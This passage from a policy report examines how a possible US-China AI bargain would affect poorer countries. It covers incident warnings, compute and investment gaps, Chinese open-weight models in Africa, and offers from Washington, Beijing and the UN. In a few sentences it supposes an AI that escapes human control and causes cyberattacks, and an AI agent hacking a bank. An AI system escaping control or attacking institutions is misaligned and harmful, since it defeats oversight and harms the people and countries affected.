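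The Financial Action Task Force, whose risk group Wagman once chaired, offers a partial precedent. This international body sets standards against money laundering. It has no treaty to enforce, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as riskier. This pressure works best against states that need foreign banks more than the banks need them. The United States and China are the two largest economies, so other countries would find it very expensive to punish either of them this way.

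### Cooperation on incidents alone

Zhang and Du ask for even less, arguing that the United States can benefit from safety cooperation without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. An AI-enabled cyberattack could spread through software and supply chains that both countries use, and through third countries, so each has an interest in helping the other contain it.

The new incident channel could serve this purpose if the two governments decided what to report. A warning that an attack came from an AI nobody controlled might stop the other side from treating it as an act of war, a mistake that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game were prone to make. But the government sending the warning would have to admit that one of its country's systems had escaped.

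Zhang and Du identify the same problem among companies. A company that reports a failure helps everyone else but suffers the consequences itself, and it may show attackers where it is vulnerable. American aviation has dealt with this by letting pilots report many of their own unintentional mistakes in confidence and avoid a penalty. A government could offer its AI companies similar protection, but no authority above Washington and Beijing can offer it to them. The two governments would have to promise in advance not to use each other's warnings as grounds for sanctions or retaliation.

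## How far poorer countries are excluded and what they have been offered

The new incident channel would carry warnings only between Washington and Beijing, even though the attacks that prompt them could spread anywhere. Many poorer countries have almost nobody to respond to such an attack. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams while low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cites in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

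### How wide the gap is

The United States and China have more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute. The World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain estimate that the two countries also attract about 65% of investment in the AI supply chain, according to Digital Watch's *WEF paper warns of widening AI investment gap*. The table's figures for other regions come from Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) and the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*.

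| Measure | Poorer regions | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute | Africa and Latin America: 3% | They have over a quarter of the world's people |
| Data-centre capacity | Sub-Saharan Africa: 0.6% | It has 18% of the world's people |
| Data centres under construction, September 2025 | Every country except the US: about 25% | The US: about 75% of 23 gigawatts |
| Working-age people who use AI, late 2025 | Global South: 14.1% | Global North: 24.7% |
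| Formal firms that use AI | India: 23% | The US: 43% |
| Origin of frameworks for governing AI | Global South: under 10% | It has 88% of the world's people |

Brookings' "Global South" appears to include China, because no group of countries without China could contain 88% of the world's people. If any of the governance frameworks are Chinese, the share from poorer countries is even smaller.

Sub-Saharan Africa has a thirtieth of the world's average data-centre capacity per person, and only 5% of its data centres are ready for AI. The gap in use is much narrower, because anyone online can use a model that runs on another continent. People in the Global North are less than twice as likely to use AI as people in the Global South. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But some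 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa are still offline.

International discussions on AI have become more open. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI, as Secretary-General António Guterres notes in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The Dialogue gave these countries a chance to speak, but it can't make rules.

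### Memory chips and the price of phones

Many people in poorer countries get online with a cheap phone, and the growth of AI is making phones more expensive. Data centres need huge quantities of memory chips, which come from the same few manufacturers that supply phone makers. The market researcher IDC says supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity. In a forecast that Android Authority reported on 3 December, IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026. It expects sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

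Part of that fall comes from phones rising above $200. A phone that cost $160 in 2025 would cost $206 after a 29% rise, and some people would still buy it. But IDC also expects total phone shipments to fall by about 14% in 2026 and again in 2027, so many people will have to keep an old phone or go without.

A slowdown could lower prices if it meant building fewer data centres. Poorer countries would then benefit without anyone sending them money, and no donor could withdraw the benefit to punish one country. Whether prices fall depends on the agreement. Davidson's proposal to cap hardware would free memory for phones, but Plan A would let compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033.

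### Access without control

Most poorer countries have far more access to AI than control over it. A country has access if its people can use AI, and control if it can change how the AI works and keep using it when a foreign company or government objects.

Open-weight models provide only part of that control. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's report, points out that running such a model at scale requires either a domestic data centre, which needs chips that the major powers control, or a commercial cloud service, often from one of those powers. Storing data within the country may not be enough either, because the laws of a cloud company's home country can apply to data it stores abroad.

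A lack of control can also leave people with a worse product. Models perform less well, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. One medical AI trained on patient data from rich countries recommended more lab tests than made sense in Nigeria when people used it there. Local engineers could correct such faults if they could retrain the model, but a customer who only rents it has to persuade the supplier to fix them.

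Some governments want "AI sovereignty", meaning their own chips, models and data centres. *AI’s Political Impact* warns that this could become a development trap, because AI is cheaper at scale and every country that builds a separate system raises costs for itself and for others. Data centres can also provoke local opposition, as they have in the Malaysian state of Johor, where residents are protesting against their rapid spread. A private developer can take its project elsewhere, but a government that has presented the project as a matter of sovereignty has to face the protests or abandon it.

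The World Bank prefers that countries buy from several suppliers and make it easy to switch between them. This is sensible advice about cost, but it protects a country only while the suppliers compete.

### Why African developers choose Chinese models

In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Munga (2026) distinguishes the race to build the most advanced model from the race to win users. The leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models on their own servers. Chinese companies more often publish open-weight models, which developers can use without paying per use. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, developers have made more than 150,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models and 83,000 of Google's.

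Cost is one reason. Sentai Simons, a Kenyan entrepreneur, used a Chinese model to build JibuDocs, which turns paper legal records into searchable databases. He adapted the model with about a million files and spent about $25,000 on development and maintenance. Simons estimates in Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026) that a commercial service such as Anthropic's Claude would have cost more than $1 million. Xinhua is Chinese state media and has reason to choose flattering examples. But allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), a report by the French broadcaster RFI, also describes Chinese models as cheaper and sometimes better at local languages.

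African developers show little loyalty to China. Sunflower, a Ugandan system that gives farmers weather forecasts and advice in more than 30 local languages, uses the Chinese model Qwen because it handled those languages better than the alternatives. For newer work, Sunflower's developer chose Google's open-weight model Gemma, which cost about the same to train, needed less compute to run and could fit on a phone. Gemma could also be trained to handle speech, which matters where many people can't read. Munga concludes that African developers would choose American models more often if American companies offered competitive products.

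These choices limit the value of what a grand bargain could offer. If Anthropic gave Simons free use of Claude, it could describe the gift as worth more than $1 million, but the gift would save him at most the $25,000 he spends now. Claude might also do the job better. But the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average this year, so access to the closed ones mainly puts a developer a few months ahead. People without the skills or hardware to run their own model would gain more.

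An agreement that banned new open-weight models would make an offer of free access to a closed model look more generous. Suppose the best closed model is worth 100 a year to a country and a free open one is worth 80, so free access to the closed model adds 20. If a ban leaves the country with an ageing open model worth only 40, the same access adds 60 by comparison, but the country is still only 20 better off than before the ban. It also now depends on a supplier that can cut it off. Poorer countries should therefore compare any offer with what they could download without a deal.

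The open models are not a guaranteed benefit either, because Alibaba can stop publishing new ones whenever it likes.

### What Washington offers

Trump launched the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to sell allies complete packages of American chips, software and services. The programme gives buyers more choice and helps them with financing, but they still have to pay. The World Bank says that major powers promote their technology abroad to gain economies of scale and to influence which rules become the global standard. More than 80% of the world's people live in developing countries, so both aims give Washington a reason to seek customers there.

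In 2025 the United States also launched the Pax Silica declaration on supply chains. Its signatories want to reduce their exposure to coercion, protect sensitive technology and explore joint investment. The World Bank lists 14 signatories, none of them in Africa or Latin America. India and the Philippines are the only poorer countries on the list. Most signatories rely on the United States for defence and trade, which suggests that Washington's offers go mainly to countries it already has ties with.

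Munga argues in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships* (2026) that the United States needs strategic relationships with emerging African markets to carry out its AI plans, and should start with Kenya. The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence* (2026) says that Washington has begun to respond to China's AI rise but that its targets remain opaque. American companies have made more specific contributions. Google has released an open dataset for African speech, and Meta has a translation project covering more than 50 African languages.

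The commitments with the most legal force often favour richer countries. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, criticise recent US trade agreements with India and Indonesia. These require the signatories to let data flow freely and to protect intellectual property more strictly, but include no real commitment to transfer technology or skills. American AI companies gain legal rights in both markets in exchange for what are mostly promises to the host countries.

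### What Beijing offers

Under its Digital Silk Road, China has been building digital infrastructure abroad since 2015, including 5G networks, undersea cables, data centres and AI laboratories. It also finances electricity, which data centres need. The Social Science Research Council cites reports from 2024 that Chinese firms were funding ten times as much new power capacity in Africa as the United States, and were doing so in 15 countries compared with three.

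Some Chinese help directly benefits people who will never run an AI model. In July China's weather agency delivered an improved early-warning system to Djibouti, with forecasts for areas three kilometres across instead of nine. China plans to extend the system to 30 countries over five years. It has also organised AI training for officials and engineers from developing countries.

China's most ambitious offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025 with headquarters in Shanghai and which had 29 founding signatories by July 2026. It could give poorer countries more of a voice than an American-led coalition such as Pax Silica, which few of them belong to. But because China proposed the organisation and would host it, members' influence will depend on how it makes decisions and who pays for it. The original proposal included no specific amount of money or compute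 for members.

Chinese projects create dependence too. A data centre with Huawei equipment needs Huawei parts and engineers, and a country that borrowed to build it still owes the money if the equipment becomes obsolete. *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* (2026) describes how African governments combine the two powers' strengths, for example by using American start-ups and innovation alongside Chinese infrastructure and training for agriculture. It warns that the rivalry also brings risks, such as exploitation of workers and foreign companies extracting local data.

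### From New Delhi to Bridgetown

In February 2026, India hosted the first global AI summit held in a poorer country. By March, 92 countries had signed the New Delhi declaration, according to a policy brief from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. The signatories, which included the United States and China, endorsed wider access to AI resources, open-source technology where appropriate, and cooperation on skills. They also took note of several voluntary platforms, including one for copying successful uses of AI from one country to another.

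The declaration is not binding, and Chandrasekhar and Ávila point out that it contains no concrete commitments to support open-source AI. The companies at the summit promised to study how people use AI and to test their models in more languages, and will report on their progress voluntarily. Washington and Beijing probably found it easier to sign the same text because it required so little of them.

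The UN has set up a Global Dialogue on AI, which is open to every member state, and a scientific panel of 40 experts, which assesses AI's risks and opportunities. Maria Ressa of the Philippines and Yoshua Bengio of Canada co-chair the panel. The General Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions, and the United States cast one of the two votes against. The panel could help a small ministry that can't afford its own AI specialists by giving it the same evidence as everyone else when a company or a superpower describes a model as safe.

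Guterres has also proposed a $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable compute in developing countries. At $40,000 per chip, the whole sum would buy 75,000 H100s, about a ninth of the number smugglers are thought to have brought into China. The fund could do more good by paying for training and connections to existing data centres. But contributions would be voluntary, and he was still promoting the fund as a proposal in November, nine months after he called for it in New Delhi.

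On 23 November Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that can't apply the standards alone. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

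This framework could eventually supply some of the standards that a grand bargain would need. But Amandeep Singh Gill says it is neither a treaty nor regulation, and there were never plans to negotiate an agreement at the Bridgetown summit. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. Trump rejected global rules four days before the summit.

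By the Bridgetown summit, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI safety and security. The Next Web reported that it promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a separate call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models.

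Macron wants companies to accept the Paris Call's principles as a condition of access to markets. If the European Union wrote that condition into law, companies would have to take it seriously, but a small country that did so alone might lose access to their products.

| Offer | What poorer countries would get | Money | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program | American chips, software and services | Financing for buyers | Buyers and sellers, through their contracts |
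| Pax Silica | A place in supply chains, for the few that join | Possible joint investment | A political declaration |
| Digital Silk Road | Networks, data centres and laboratories | Chinese finance for individual projects | Borrowers and builders, through their contracts |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | A seat in a Chinese-led body | No sum in the original proposal | Its members, to the extent that they agree rules |
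| New Delhi declaration | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools and skills | No committed sum | Nobody |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Shared evidence and a hearing | No fund for recipients | Nobody, as far as AI development is concerned |
| UN fund for AI | Skills, data and compute | $3 billion proposed | Nobody |
| Guterres's framework | Safety standards and help applying them | Not settled | Nobody |
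| Paris Call | Safety tests and incident alerts | No committed sum | Nobody legally |

The funded offers in the table are mostly sales, loans and investments by countries that expect something in return. The offers meant for everyone have little or no funding. None of them requires the United States or China to share a fixed part of AI's gains.

### What poorer countries ask for

Mottley wants AI companies to answer for the harm they cause. At the Bridgetown summit she agreed that a company should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wants governments to buy a model only if they get a "kill switch" that can cut it off in an emergency.

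A kill switch would work best on a closed model, because the supplier can stop serving a whole country. It would be much less useful against the open-weight models that many African developers prefer, since copies could keep running on private computers. It would also not help a country that wanted to keep using a model its supplier had switched off. A government worried about both unwanted models and lost access would need the right to stop a service and a guarantee that the supplier would not cut it off.

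The summit's participants also asked for access to a basic amount of compute through shared regional pools of chips. South Africa's national supercomputing centre already provides this on a small scale to researchers from neighbouring countries. India has gone further at home, where the government pays for access to about 18,000 privately owned chips. It covers up to 40% of the cost for start-ups and researchers, or all of it for start-ups that build foundational models. Sharma and Munga add that firms in the scheme give the government a stake of about 2–4%. Smaller countries can't easily copy this because they have less money and less bargaining power with suppliers.

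African writers and governments disagree about whether the main danger is missing out on AI or being harmed by it. The African Union's AI strategy presents AI as a way to skip the traditional route through industrialisation, according to Africa Is Country's *The stories shaping Africa’s AI future* (2026). Others see Africans as exposed to surveillance, bias and exclusion. People who fear missing out may object to a slowdown, while those who fear harm may welcome one if it also covers the systems that affect them now, such as biased loan-approval systems, which a ban on superintelligence alone would do little about.

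The World Bank supports faster adoption. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, writes in the foreword to its report that developing countries should "leave it to the rich world to agonize" about human extinction. AI could automate less than a tenth of jobs in these countries, compared with more than a third in high-income countries. Cheap AI tools are also already helping. In Ghana, an AI tutor that works by text message produced nearly a year's progress in mathematics for as little as $5 per student. But the report warns that AI could eliminate entry-level jobs in call centres and software, which have been a route into the middle class.

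That advice is reasonable for an education ministry with a small budget but risky as a negotiating position. An AI that escaped control could harm people in poorer countries too, and governments that ignore this risk leave others to write the rules. Participants in Bridgetown instead urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

They also disagree about how freely to share. Governments in New Delhi praised open technology, but Chandrasekhar and Ávila fear that poorer countries will build public datasets that large AI companies then use without paying. Latin America's LatAm-GPT project is a compromise. More than 30 institutions have contributed data under licences that allow specific uses, such as training the model, and they generally keep ownership of the data. This protects them better than putting all of it online, although nobody yet knows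 how well the model will perform or whether it can cover its costs.

Citizens' groups often want different things from their governments. At the Global Dialogue, the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement* (2026) called for the Global South to lead an approach to AI that respects human rights and environmental limits. Many governments are competing for data centres, while residents in Brazil and Mexico, as in Johor, oppose some of them. A bargain that offered poorer countries data centres could satisfy their finance ministries but anger people living nearby.

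### Would a middle-power AI project include them?

Under the Paris Peace Forum's blueprint, mid-sized economies would build advanced AI together. Together, all countries other than the United States and China have about a quarter as much AI compute as the United States. Companies already use that compute, so it couldn't all go to one project. But the project would need to match only one leading laboratory, which is far easier than matching the whole United States.

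Poorer countries would have little influence if votes depended on money. In a project costing $100 billion, a government that invested $10 million would have 0.01% of the votes. Forethought's design for an international project without China ties votes to money in this way, and all nine of its founding countries are rich. A fairer design could also give votes for other contributions, such as clean electricity or speech data in languages that existing models handle badly. Brazil, which gets 88% of its electricity from renewable sources, could be a strong candidate to host data centres.

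Even without votes, poorer countries could benefit from a third supplier. If the project published its models or sold them on guaranteed terms, their governments could use that offer to negotiate with American and Chinese companies. If it kept its models for members, it would be one more group that excludes them. That seems more likely unless the founders agree on access at the start, since they would be spending heavily to escape dependence on others and would want an advantage in return.

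A third competitor could also make the race more dangerous. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, with complete enmity between the teams, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. The middle powers could avoid this by joining an agreement between the United States and China. Their project might then give them a stronger claim to a seat in the talks, but most poorer countries would have to rely on them to share it.

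### Would a settlement bring fewer offers?

The United States and China are making offers to poorer countries because they are rivals, and those offers might not last if the two settled their competition over AI. After the Cold War, aid from the main donor countries fell from 0.33% of their national income in 1992 to 0.22% in 1997, partly because of budget problems but also because donors had less reason to compete for allies.

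Rivalry has not made rich countries more generous overall. Aid fell by about $52 billion in 2025, when competition over AI was already intense, a drop 17 times the size of the proposed UN fund. The rivals also choose partners that are useful to them. Kenya has a technology industry and India has an enormous market, so both can expect attention that a small low-income country can't. A government may have to choose between incompatible systems, or lose access to one power's technology because it has become too close to the other.

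A settlement could offer poorer countries benefits that rivalry doesn't. It could guarantee that neither power will cut off civilian AI services for political reasons, though none of the main drafts does so. If it limited data centres, it could also relieve the shortage of memory for cheap phones. But some of the drafts would end the release of new open-weight models, probably the most valuable thing poorer countries have gained from the rivalry so far.

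On present evidence, a settlement between the United States and China without binding terms on sharing would probably leave poorer countries with fewer offers than they have now. They could still be better off if it prevented a disaster, but they would get that protection whether or not anyone paid them. Their best chance of securing payment and guaranteed access is therefore before the two powers sign, while both still want their support.
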